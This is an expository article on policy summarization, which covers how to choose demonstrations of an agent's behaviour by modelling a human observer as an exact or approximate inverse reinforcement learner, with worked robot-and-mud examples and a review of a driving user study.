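# Choosing Which Agent Behaviour to Show by Modelling the Human Observer

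## The problem of choosing what to show

Policy summarization is the task of choosing a few examples of an artificial agent's behaviour so that a person who studies them can anticipate what the agent will do in other situations. An agent here is any program or robot that repeatedly observes a situation and picks an action, such as a self-driving car, a robot vacuum cleaner, or a program that recommends drugs for a patient. People who have to work beside an agent, choose between two of them, or decide how much to let one do unsupervised need an idea of how it will behave. They can get one by watching it act, but someone has to decide which actions to show them. One group of methods decides this with a computational model of the person watching. The model predicts what she would infer from each possible set of examples, and the method shows her the set that should teach her the most.

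Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne named the problem in *Agent Strategy Summarization* (2018) and set it as a challenge for their field (later papers mostly write "policy" instead of "strategy"). At the time, most research on explaining agents dealt with one decision after the fact, such as why a car had just braked. Amir and her co-authors wanted an overview in advance, covering many situations. The literature that followed is still fairly small. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Of these, 13 summarise a policy through sequences of behaviour and 8 do so through single critical states, while 88 try to make the policy itself readable, for instance as a decision tree.

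### Why watching at random teaches little

A state is a full description of the agent's situation at one moment. For a self-driving car, it includes speed, weather, road conditions, the distance to everything nearby and other sensor readings, so there are far more possible states than anyone could review. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) point out in *Summarizing agent strategies* that even an experienced driver has never met or imagined many of them, such as a tyre exploding on the next car. Showing people the raw footage doesn't help much, because they may well give up or stop paying attention before anything worth seeing happens. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car that sits in traffic for an hour.

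There is a worse problem than boredom, which is that an agent's behaviour in ordinary situations often fits almost any account of what drives it. To see why, it helps to have a little notation. A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives the agent's action in every state. Most agents in this literature act so as to collect as much reward as they can over time, where the reward is a number attached to each step, and researchers usually write that number as a weighted sum:

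$$R(s,a,s') = w_1\phi_1(s,a,s') + w_2\phi_2(s,a,s') + \dots$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action and $s'$ is the next state. Each $\phi$ is a reward feature, a measurable property of the step, and each $w$ is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that receives a large reward for picking up dirt and a large penalty for falling down stairs. The balance between the two may lead it to take a conservative path near a staircase.

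Suppose a car's reward has two features, progress along the road and closeness to other vehicles, with a negative weight on the second. A cautious car has a large negative weight there and an aggressive car a small one. On an empty road the closeness feature is always zero, so its weight has no effect. Both cars drive at the speed limit and stay in lane, and an observer can't tell them apart however long they drive. If the car has to merge into a lane where there is another vehicle, the weight matters: the aggressive car speeds up and cuts in front, while the cautious one brakes and merges behind. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, use this case to argue that some environments are far more informative than others. Random sampling picks situations in proportion to how often the agent meets them, so if most driving is uneventful, most of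 a random sample will be too.

The person watching the agent, called the observer, sees a limited set of demonstrations called a summary. Each demonstration is either a single state with the action taken there or a trajectory, which is a run of consecutive states and actions. Researchers usually fix the size of the summary in advance at some budget $k$, which represents the time and effort the observer can spare. Amir and Amir, for example, used five clips of 40 steps each from agents playing a version of Pac-Man. Researchers can instead look for the smallest summary that meets some guarantee, such as covering every region of the state space.

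### Importance heuristics

Suppose we can show only five clips of the agent. One way to choose them is to score every state and show the highest-scoring ones. An importance heuristic computes this score from the agent alone, usually from how much the agent's choice of action matters in that state.

The standard version relies on a quantity called $Q$. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes $a$ now and follows its policy from then on, generally with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Many agents learn an estimate of $Q$ in training, so the numbers are already there. Amir and Amir define the importance of a state as the gap between the best action and the worst:

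$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Their example is a car approaching a motorway exit. Missing the exit means a long delay, so the $Q$ values are far apart and the state counts as important. In a city, where the next turning would serve nearly as well, the values are close together and the state scores low. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent in simulation, computes $I(s)$ at each step and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring states so far, each with some of the steps before and after it for context.

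Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average $Q$ value from the highest, where Amir and Amir subtract the lowest, and call a state critical when the result exceeds a threshold. If a state has four actions worth 10, 10, 10 and 0, the best-minus-worst score is 10, but the best-minus-average score is only 2.5 because nearly any action will turn out fine. If the actions are worth 10, 0, 0 and 0, the first score is still 10 and the second rises to 7.5. Subtracting the average therefore picks out states where the agent has to find one right action, whereas subtracting the minimum also picks out states with a single disastrous option that no sensible agent would consider. For agents that choose actions at random with certain probabilities, the same paper also defines a state as critical if the agent concentrates its probability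 on very few actions, which can be checked without $Q$ values.

These scores take little compute, and in user studies they have helped people judge agents better. But if an agent is badly trained, its $Q$ values are poor and the scores may miss states that people would think important. And because the basic score rates each state separately, a summary can fill up with near-copies of the same moment. Amir and Amir addressed this with a variant that makes each new state compete with the most similar state already in the summary.

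A deeper limitation is that the formula includes nothing about the observer. One of the critical states in Huang and Bhatia's paper is the vehicle directly ahead slamming on its brakes. The score is high because a wrong action there means a crash. But a cautious car and an aggressive car would both brake, so an observer who expects any working car to brake cannot tell which of the two she is riding in. She does learn that the car is competent. This largely meets the paper's aim, which was to help people decide sensibly whether to deploy a robot and when to take over from it. But the scene is close to useless for predicting what the car will do at the next merge. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) criticises methods that select key states more generally, because they take no account of what the person already believes.

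### Choosing examples for a known learner

The alternative is to choose behaviour by predicting what the observer would conclude from it. This idea comes from machine teaching, which Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines as the problem of finding the best training set when both the learning algorithm and the target are known. The teacher already has the target model and looks for data that will lead the learner to it, whereas ordinary machine learning starts with data and looks for a model.

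*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses a small example to show how a teacher can reduce the number of items a student needs. The student has to learn a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, where items below the cut-off are labelled negative and items above it positive. If the items arrive at random, the student needs about 1,000 of them. A student who can choose which items to ask about can halve the remaining interval each time, and needs about 10. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs to show only two items, one just below it and one just above.

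The right examples depend on how the student learns. Suppose the target is a line through the origin with slope 2, and the teacher shows the single point $x=1$, $y=2$. A student who fits the line by ordinary least squares gets the slope right. A student who uses ridge regression, a method that pulls estimates towards zero, gets a slope of 1 from the same point if the strength of the pull is 1. To get this second student to the correct slope, the teacher would have to show the false point $x=1$, $y=4$. Someone summarising an agent cannot do this, because the demonstrations must be things the agent really does, so the teacher can only choose which true examples to include.

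A human student's learning algorithm is unknown, so a cognitive model has to take its place. Zhu suggested that a "good enough" model would suffice, and cited a 2014 experiment in which people learned to sort items into two categories. Those who trained on a set optimised for a model of limited memory scored 72.5% on the test, against 69.8% for those who trained on random items. The difference was statistically significant but small.

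Researchers have mostly modelled a person watching an agent as one of two kinds of learner. The first uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). She infers the agent's goals from its behaviour, in effect estimating its reward weights, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those goals in a new situation. The second uses imitation learning (IL). She doesn't infer goals, but predicts that the agent will do what it did in the most similar situation she has seen. Suppose a program prescribes drugs based on blood tests. An IRL observer might decide that the program is trying to lower one particular marker, and use that to predict its prescriptions. An IL observer finds a patient with similar results and expects the same prescription. The two observers need different summaries of the agent's behaviour. The IRL observer can use a single well-chosen trade-off to predict what the agent will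 do in very different situations, while the IL observer needs examples spread across the kinds of case she will have to predict.

### The objective and what it leaves open

Huang and Held's 2017 paper had already applied this way of thinking to human observers of a simulated car. In their 2018 paper Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne proposed finding states through the agent's own reasoning or through people's judgement of what matters, and said nothing of modelling the observer's inferences; the longer 2019 version added that as a separate direction. The general statement of the problem is in Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*:

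$$\max_{T \subseteq \mathcal{D}} \; \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |T| = k$$

The collection $\mathcal{D}$ contains all state-action pairs that the agent's policy $\pi^*$ produces, and a candidate summary $T$ contains $k$ of them. From $T$, the observer model $M$ infers a policy $\hat{\pi}(T,M)$, which predicts the agent's action in every state, including those the observer has never seen. The function $\rho$ measures how similar this inferred policy is to $\pi^*$, and the best summary is the $T$ with the highest similarity. Because $\rho$ scores the summary as a whole, a near-copy of a demonstration already in $T$ raises the score only if the modelled observer would learn something more from it. This reduces the need for a separate rule to keep the summary varied.

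The formula does not specify the observer model, the similarity measure, how to search for $T$, or whether the summary is fixed beforehand or adapts to the observer as she learns. Methods in this field differ in these choices.

Search is the most technical of the four. Lage and colleagues drew summaries of 24 states from a grid of 81 coloured tiles, one of their test environments. There are more than $10^{20}$ ways to choose 24 tiles out of 81, so trying them all is infeasible even in such a small environment. Most methods are greedy, meaning they repeatedly add whichever demonstration improves the score most. This has been proven to come close to the best possible set for some observer models, but not for others.

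The similarity measure determines what counts as having understood the agent. One natural measure is reconstruction accuracy, the share of unseen states in which the observer predicts the action correctly. Another is regret, the reward the agent would lose by following the predicted trajectory instead of its best one. The two can give very different results. An observer who is right in 95 states out of 100 but expects the vacuum cleaner to drive off the top stair has high accuracy but very high regret in that state. If she instead often confuses two equally short routes, her accuracy is low even though the agent would lose no reward by following her predictions. Lage and colleagues used a different measure for each of their observers. For the IL observer, they counted wrong predictions. For the IRL observer, they counted a summary as successful only if the agent's true policy was optimal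 under the reward she inferred. Huang and Held's paper maximises the probability that the observer assigns to the true weights, without comparing policies.

A fixed summary is the same for everyone, which makes experiments easier to compare. For that reason, all participants in Narayan's thesis, which builds on the framework of Lage and colleagues, saw one fixed sequence of demonstrations, although the underlying model could have tailored the sequence to each learner. Tailoring requires some evidence about the individual. A teacher can get it by asking the learner to predict the agent's next move and using the answer to revise the observer model, but these questions take up some of the learner's time.

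Most of the uncertainty lies in the observer model, which Amir and colleagues called a key challenge in their 2019 paper. When someone watches a few clips of a search-and-rescue robot, nobody knows in advance whether she will try to work out the robot's goals or simply remember what it did.

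## Observers who infer the agent's reward exactly

The simplest observer model assumes that the observer tries to work out the agent's goals and makes no mistakes. She starts by considering every possible set of reward weights. After each demonstration, she permanently discards any set under which some other behaviour would have earned the agent more, and she treats the remaining sets as equally likely. Huang and colleagues call this exact inference. Nobody really reasons this way, but the model turns choosing a summary into a geometry problem that a computer can solve quickly, and most of the more realistic models start from it.

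### From an action to a constraint

To discard weights, the observer has to compare what the agent did with what it could have done. She does this with feature expectations, which are the totals of each reward feature that the agent can expect to accumulate from some point onwards:

$$\mu(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

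The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. $\phi$ is the whole list of reward features, so $\mu$ is a list of the same length. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. If the features are steps taken and mud tiles crossed, and we ignore discounting, then $\mu$ is the number of steps and mud tiles on the rest of the route.

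Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the total reward the agent can expect is the same weighted sum of the totals. In symbols, $Q(s,a) = w \cdot \mu(s,a)$, where the dot means multiplying each weight by its total and adding up the results. An agent that takes $a$ when it could have taken $b$ must expect at least as much reward from $a$. It follows that

$$w \cdot \big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\big) \ge 0$$

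The bracket contains only known numbers, so this is a linear inequality in the weights. Each set of weights is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The inequality cuts this space in two along a flat surface through the origin, and the weights that fit the demonstration lie on one side, called a half-space. A state-action pair gives one half-space for each alternative action, and a trajectory gives the half-spaces from every state-action pair along it.

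The weights that satisfy all these constraints form the behavioural equivalence class (BEC) of the demonstration. A whole policy also has a BEC, which we get by applying the constraint in every state. Ng and Russell derived this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Researchers still use it; for example, Narayan selected demonstrations with half-space constraints in 2025.

### A robot that has to deal with mud

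Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a delivery robot that trades off muddy ground against longer routes. In a simplified version, the robot loses 1 point of reward for each step and 3 for each mud tile it crosses. The observer knows the step penalty but not the mud penalty, $m$. The reward weights on steps and mud are then $(-1, -m)$.

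Suppose the direct route to the customer takes 4 steps and crosses one mud tile, while the shortest clean route takes 6 steps. The robot takes the clean route. Its totals for steps and mud are $(6, 0)$, against $(4, 1)$ for the direct route, and the difference is $(2, -1)$. The constraint becomes

$$(-1)(2) + (-m)(-1) \ge 0, \quad \text{so} \quad m \ge 2$$

The robot accepted two extra steps to avoid the mud, so the mud must cost at least as much as two steps.

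On another map the shortest way around the mud takes 8 steps, and this time the robot goes straight through. The difference is now $(4,1) - (8,0) = (-4, 1)$, which gives $4 - m \ge 0$, or $m \le 4$. If $m$ were greater than 4, the robot would have gone around.

A third map has no mud. Every route's mud total is zero, so $m$ drops out of the inequality and the observer learns nothing about it, as with the two cars on the empty road.

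After the detour and the crossing, the observer knows that $m$ is between 2 and 4. If she first thought any cost from 0 to 10 was possible, the detour alone would remove a fifth of that range and the crossing alone three fifths. Together they leave a fifth. A second two-step detour around a single mud tile would remove nothing more. Each value she discards might have led her to a wrong prediction, so a smaller BEC means a more informative summary. With three features, the remaining weights form a patch on the surface of a sphere, and Lee and his co-authors use the area of this patch as their measure.

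The observer doesn't need to know the exact cost of a mud tile if the robot only ever has to decide about one at a time. Two routes between the same points on a grid always differ by an even number of steps, so any cost strictly between 2 and 4 gives the right prediction. But suppose the robot reaches three mud tiles in a row, with an 8-step detour around them. Crossing would cost 9, so the robot goes around. An observer who believes $m$ is 2.5 would calculate a crossing cost of 7.5 and expect the robot to go through. The policy's BEC is therefore narrower when the policy covers maps like this one, and the summary has to convey more information.

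### Shrinking the volume of possible weights

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, were the first to choose demonstrations with these constraints. Their algorithm confines the weights to a box, draws many random points from it and counts how many satisfy all the constraints so far, to estimate the volume of weights that the learner still considers possible. It then repeatedly adds the demonstration that shrinks this volume most. A demonstration never removes more volume late in the sequence than it would have earlier, so greedy selection removes at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the volume that the best set of the same size would remove.

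The algorithm was tested on two small maps with two tasks each. On one map, the agent could reach its goal by a short path over dark ground or a long path over light ground. When dark ground carried the higher penalty, the algorithm selected a single demonstration, starting where the two routes were almost equally good. A learning program could also learn the policy from demonstrations with random starting points, but it needed on average 16 times as many on this map and 8 times as many on the other.

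People rarely find such examples on their own. Cakmak and Lopes asked 40 people to act as teachers and choose demonstrations for the same tasks, and only 5 chose an optimal set. Another 40 first read advice, including that a path is more informative if the alternatives are also good options. Of these, 17 chose an optimal set.

However, estimating the volume by random sampling becomes unreliable as the number of features grows, and someone has to decide how small the volume must be before the algorithm stops. Ties cause a worse problem, because if two actions are equally good in some state and the summary includes both, the constraints force their values to be exactly equal. The remaining weights then lie on a flat slice of the space, which has no volume, so the algorithm stops as though the learner knew the reward exactly.

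### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a small set of demonstrations that reproduces all the flat sides of the policy's BEC, without using volumes. The BEC has a limited number of these sides, so they can treat the search as a set cover problem, which means finding the fewest groups that together include every item on a list. Here the items are constraints and the groups are demonstrations. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), has five steps.

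1. Compute the agent's optimal policy from its true weights, and the feature expectations of every action in every state.
2. Write down the half-space constraint for each optimal action against each alternative. Together these define the policy's BEC.
3. Remove the redundant constraints. Once the observer knows that mud costs at least 2, it adds nothing to tell her that it costs at least 1. To test a constraint, the algorithm takes it out and uses linear programming to check whether the others already enforce it.
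4. Run the policy from every possible starting state and record which of the remaining constraints each trajectory would teach.
5. Pick the trajectory that covers the most constraints, cross these off, and repeat until none are left.

The third step can shorten the list a great deal. Brown and Niekum use a grid of six cells as an example, with an exit in the top left corner and a grey cell next to it. The agent can move in four directions, so there are many comparisons, but only two constraints remain. One is that white cells don't have a positive reward. The other comes from the top right corner, where the agent can reach the exit through the grey cell in two moves or go around it in four. It goes around, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for a grey cell must be at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. (Without discounting the figure would be 3, because the longer route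 passes through three white cells instead of the grey one.) A demonstration that starts in this corner is enough to convey the whole BEC. Another demonstration in the paper starts elsewhere, and is consistent with grey and white cells having the same penalty.

In the mud example, the two constraints that matter are $m \ge 2$ and $m \le 4$. SCOT could cover them with one detour and one crossing. But if a longer delivery goes around one mud tile and then through another, SCOT will choose that delivery because it covers both constraints at once.

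Brown and Niekum prove that SCOT always terminates, and they give it the same 63% guarantee. The guarantee holds for learners that enforce the half-space constraints. Several standard IRL programs do this if the demonstrations contain no errors. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the guarantee means that the greedy choice covers at least 63% of the constraints that the best set of that size would cover. Brown and Niekum state it for the number of demonstrations needed to cover every constraint, but the standard result for that case is weaker. The greedy method can need more demonstrations than the minimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints.

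They tested SCOT on 20 random grids of 81 cells, where each cell had one of eight features. Every demonstration was a single state-action pair and the learner was a Bayesian IRL program. The results were as follows:

| Method | Pairs shown | Wrong actions | Reward lost | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and Lopes, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | 0 |
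| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1 |
| SCOT with redundant constraints | 66.7 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 12 |

The older method stopped too early, after nearly three hours of computing. The comparison with random pairs is fairer because those summaries were about the same size as SCOT's. In that comparison, SCOT reduced the share of wrong actions from 10% to under 1%. The random pairs did much better on reward than this suggests, so most of their remaining mistakes must have had little effect on it. These results are for a program that infers rewards in nearly the way SCOT assumes.

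SCOT determines how many demonstrations to show, so Lage and colleagues stopped it when it reached their budget and added random trajectories when it fell short.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) extend this work to the choice of environment in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if the routes available there don't differ in all the ways that matter elsewhere. The map without mud is an extreme case. Their algorithm first picks a few environments that together make all the constraints available, then picks examples within them. They generated 50 small grid worlds and held 10 back for testing. A learner taught this way lost no reward on the held-out grids, while one that received the same number of random examples did. They also compared demonstrations with other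 kinds of feedback, such as stating which of two trajectories is better. With only five items of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most, because each one implies that its trajectory is better than many alternatives. In their setting, a person teaches a machine, so these results also provide little evidence about human observers.

### Where the model breaks

Multiplying all the reward weights by 10 doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so no demonstration can reveal their scale. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. If all the weights are zero, every policy is optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, so an observer who discards only what the evidence rules out can never discard this possibility. Lee and his co-authors fix the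 scale and exclude the all-zero case by requiring the squares of the weights to add up to 1.

The observer can predict behaviour without knowing the reward's scale. Brown and Niekum show that a learner loses nothing by using any weights in the policy's BEC, provided that they don't give every state the same reward. Strictly, the weights must not lie on the edge of the BEC either. If the observer infers a penalty of exactly 2 for mud, she will think the two-step detour and the direct route are equally good, and may predict the wrong one.

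The assumptions about the observer's knowledge are more serious. She has to know which features affect the agent's reward and be unsure only of their weights. Lee's full version of the delivery robot also earns 3.5 for recharging its battery. Suppose that, on a map with no mud, the robot goes two steps out of its way to reach a charging station. An observer who doesn't know that charging earns a reward can't explain the detour with any mud cost, so the robot seems to have wasted two steps. If there had been mud on the direct route, she would have wrongly concluded that the robot was avoiding it.

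The agent also has to behave optimally. Say the robot mistakenly crosses a mud tile that it could have avoided with a two-step detour. The observer concludes that $m$ is at most 2. If she has already seen it make such a detour, she now believes that $m$ is exactly 2, and she has permanently ruled out the true value of 3. Exact inference also causes problems when a teacher tests the observer and uses her answers to revise the model. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, point out that it can't handle conflicting information, such as when a person fails a question about something that the model assumes she has learned. If her answer implies a mud cost below 2 and the demonstrations imply one above it, no weights are consistent with both.

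The exact observer also ignores that someone chose the demonstrations for her. If mud cost 10, a helpful teacher would probably have shown her a much longer detour, so a two-step detour suggests that the true cost isn't far above 2. Brown and Niekum built a learner that makes this kind of inference by favouring rewards for which the demonstrations would have been a good choice for teaching. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, it learned from fewer demonstrations than an ordinary Bayesian learner.

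To generate the alternatives an observer considers, SCOT changes one action at a time and lets the agent continue as usual. Lee and his co-authors doubt that people go through a route so methodically, and prefer to compare it with the route a person would have expected.

Perhaps the least realistic consequence of the model is that an observer needs so few demonstrations. In Huang and colleagues' driving study, exact inference selected a single example. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier paper from Lee's group, applied SCOT to a delivery task, where it chose two of 25,600 possible demonstrations. These lie at the point where the agent would switch to a different choice, so to learn from them the observer has to notice that the alternative was nearly as good and work out how close it was. In the paper's first experiment, 54 people watched the same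 number of demonstrations with low, medium or maximum information, across three tasks. Those who saw the maximum-information demonstrations, which SCOT chose, gave the optimal answer in 61% of tests, against 65% with medium information and 67% with low. The differences were not statistically significant, but people also rated SCOT's demonstrations as the least informative of the three.

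## Observers who infer the reward approximately

An exact observer discards a set of reward weights if another route would have earned the agent even slightly more under those weights. People are less precise, and may not see exactly where the robot went. In 2017 Huang and colleagues loosened the exact model in several ways and tested whether summaries chosen for a less precise observer teach real people more. Their 2019 journal version also analyses what happens when the observer model is wrong. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), gives many of the details.

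### Tolerating near misses

The approximate observer starts with a prior belief $P(w)$ about the agent's weights $w$ and revises it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(w \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid w)$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the trajectory she sees in the $i$-th environment, and $P(\xi_i \mid w)$ is how likely she would find it if the agent had weights $w$. For the exact observer, this likelihood is 1 if the trajectory is optimal for $w$ and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues make it depend on a distance $d$ between the trajectory the agent took and the one it would have taken with weights $w$. They consider two forms:

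- **Hard elimination:** the observer keeps $w$ if $d \le \tau$ and discards it otherwise, where $\tau$ is her tolerance.
- **Down-weighting:** the likelihood is $e^{-\lambda d}$, so she finds $w$ less plausible as $d$ grows but never rules it out. A larger $\lambda$ makes her stricter.

In the mud example, the delivery robot loses 1 point for each step and $m$ points for each mud tile, and it makes a two-step detour around a single tile. If $m$ were 1.8, going around would have wasted 0.2 points, so the exact observer rejects 1.8. An observer with a tolerance of 0.5 points keeps it. She rejects only values for which the waste, $2 - m$, is more than 0.5, which leaves $m \ge 1.5$. On another map, the robot crosses one mud tile because the way around is four steps longer, and the same reasoning gives $m - 4 \le 0.5$, or $m \le 4.5$. After both demonstrations, she believes that $m$ is between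 1.5 and 4.5. That is 30% of a range from 0 to 10, compared with 20% for the exact observer.

The tolerance also affects which demonstrations are worth showing. When the robot makes an 8-step detour around three mud tiles in a row, an exact observer learns that $3m \ge 8$, so $m$ is at least 2.67. For the tolerant observer, $8 - 3m \le 0.5$, so $m$ is at least 2.5. Her tolerance loosens the bound by only a sixth of a point here, compared with half a point on the single-tile maps, because any error about the mud counts three times. A good summary for her therefore includes choices where the alternatives differ a lot in the feature she is unsure about.

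Down-weighting makes repetition useful. With $\lambda = 1$, one two-step detour multiplies the plausibility of $m = 1$ by 0.37, and a second reduces it to 0.14 of its original value. Under hard elimination, the second detour would add nothing. Down-weighting also handles conflicting evidence better, because it never eliminates every possible weight.

### Distance in reward, in space and in kind

The mud calculations measure distance in reward. For each candidate $w$, the observer compares the reward of the best trajectory with the reward of the one she saw, counting both with the weights $w$:

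$$d_r = w \cdot \mu(\xi^w) - w \cdot \mu(\xi)$$

Here $\xi^w$ is the best trajectory for $w$, and $\mu$ is the list of feature totals along a trajectory. With hard elimination and a tolerance of zero, this reduces to the exact observer.

People may instead confuse trajectories that look alike. For this case Huang and colleagues use the average straight-line distance between the agent's position and the position it would have had at the same moment with weights $w$:

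$$d_e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s_t^{w} - s_t \rVert$$

The third and coarsest measure groups trajectories into strategies, such as merging in front of another car or merging behind it. The distance is zero within a strategy and infinite between strategies. Hard elimination and down-weighting give the same result under this measure, so there are five different models rather than six.

Suppose an observer watches the two-step detour and considers $m = 1.9$. The distance in reward is only 0.1, so an observer who compares rewards with a tolerance of 0.5 keeps this value. An observer who compares paths treats $m = 1.9$ and $m = 0.1$ alike, because a robot with either value would have driven straight through the mud. She rejects both if the detour swings out wide, but may keep both if it runs close beside the mud. A summary for her should contain behaviour that looks clearly different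 from the alternatives, however close they are in reward. She is still idealised, because she works out the best route for every candidate without error and is imprecise only when she compares it with what she saw.

Down-weighting by reward turns out to be equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL, a method from 2008 for learning rewards from noisy demonstrations. In that method, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to $e^{\lambda w \cdot \mu(\xi)}$. For a given $w$, the reward of the best trajectory is a constant, so we can subtract it in the exponent without changing the proportions:

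$$e^{\lambda w \cdot \mu(\xi)} \;\propto\; e^{\lambda \left(w \cdot \mu(\xi) - w \cdot \mu(\xi^w)\right)} = e^{-\lambda d_r}$$

The formula is the same as in the usual setting, where the demonstrator makes mistakes and the learner allows for them. Here, the imprecision is in the observer, and the agent makes no mistakes.

Strictly, the equivalence holds only if the probabilities of all trajectories are normalised to add up to 1 for each $w$. Huang and colleagues left out the normalisation in their experiments because it made little difference to the results. It does make some difference in the mud example. With two possible routes and $\lambda = 1$, the detour has a probability of 0.5 if $m = 2$ and 0.73 if $m = 3$, so the observer finds $m = 3$ more likely. Without normalisation, both values have a likelihood of 1 and she has no reason to prefer either.

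### Choosing examples and setting the tolerance

To build a summary, the algorithm computes the agent's best trajectory in every available environment and calculates how much probability the observer would assign to the true weights after seeing it. It adds the environment whose trajectory gives the highest probability, updates the observer's predicted belief, and repeats. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no further example would raise the probability. In their driving study, Huang and colleagues represented the possible weights by 1,000 randomly drawn candidates, all equally likely at the start.

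For hard elimination, this greedy search has the same 63% guarantee as the algorithm of Cakmak and Lopes, but applied to the number of candidates eliminated. The guarantee again follows from submodularity, which here means that a demonstration never eliminates more candidates late in the sequence than it would have earlier. Since all the remaining candidates are equally likely, eliminating more of them also raises the probability of the true weights.

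The guarantee covers only the number of wrong candidates eliminated, so the observer's final belief can still be much less accurate than the best set of examples would make it. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong candidates and the best set would eliminate them all. A greedy set could leave 367 of them and still meet the guarantee. The observer would then assign the true weights a probability of 1 in 368, whereas the best set would make her certain. There is no guarantee of this kind with down-weighting.

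The models also need values for $\tau$ and $\lambda$. If $\tau$ is too large, hardly any demonstration eliminates anything, and if it is too small, one or two examples appear to be enough. Huang and colleagues assumed that people can learn from examples but need several. They tried powers of ten from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$ for each model, and required the probability of the true weights to rise by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last. Among the values that met this condition, they chose the one that produced the most distinct examples. They used no human data at this stage, so the number of examples in each summary largely reflects their assumption about people and is not evidence for it.

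### The driving study

Huang and colleagues tested the models with a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. The car starts in the middle lane, and its goal is either to merge into the right lane or to drive straight on. There is one other vehicle, whose lane, distance and speed vary. This gives 21,216 environments, of which 14,144 are uninformative because the car can reach its goal without having to deal with the other vehicle. The rest are of three kinds:

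- **Merging (3,536):** the other vehicle is in the right lane, and the car has to merge in front of it or behind it.
- **Braking (1,768):** the other vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and the car either stays behind it or changes lanes to pass.
- **Tailgating (1,768):** the other vehicle is close behind, and the car either changes lanes or speeds up.

The car's reward has five features: closeness to the other vehicle, acceleration, deviation from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. The weights make the car fairly tolerant of being near other vehicles.

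Before recruiting anyone, the researchers tried each summary on simulated observers. An exact observer learned the weights perfectly from every summary, even from eight random scenes. If people were exact observers, it would hardly matter which scenes they saw. The approximate observers learned very little from the random scenes. Summaries designed for an observer who compares paths also worked fairly well for most of the other simulated observers.

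The researchers then recruited 191 people online and assigned each of them to one of six summaries, one for exact inference and one for each of the five approximate models. They excluded 30 people who, at the end of the study, could not name the car's two possible goals. This left 161, or about 27 per summary. After watching the demonstrations, participants saw six new scenes, one for each of the strategies above. In each scene they picked the car's actual trajectory out of four, and rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each trajectory matched the car's driving style. Their score was their confidence in the chosen trajectory if it was correct, and minus that number if it was wrong. Someone who guessed at random with a confidence of 4 would average −2.

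Exact inference selected a single scene in which every wrong candidate would have produced a path at least slightly different from the real one, but a person watching a video could easily miss such differences. The approximate models selected more examples, but most of these models did little better than exact inference with real people. The number of examples did not correlate with the scores ($r = 0.03$), so showing more scenes didn't help in itself.

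The best summary came from the model that measures distance in space and uses hard elimination. People who saw it scored significantly higher than those who saw the exact-inference summary ($p = 0.025$). The $p$-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two summaries were equally good. Across the five approximate models, measuring distance in space worked best on average and measuring distance in reward worked worst, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.07$). Hard elimination and down-weighting performed about equally well. Huang and colleagues suggest that people judge a candidate by whether the car's path looks right and find it easier to keep track of what is possible than of exact probabilities.

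The $p$-values overstate the strength of these comparisons. The researchers picked the best of five models using the same scores they then used to compare it with exact inference. A simple correction for choosing among five models multiplies the $p$-value by five, to 0.125, which is no longer significant. The reported degrees of freedom for the comparison of distances are also odd, because they imply more observations than the 161 people in the study. Possibly, the strategy model fills two places in the design and its participants were counted twice.

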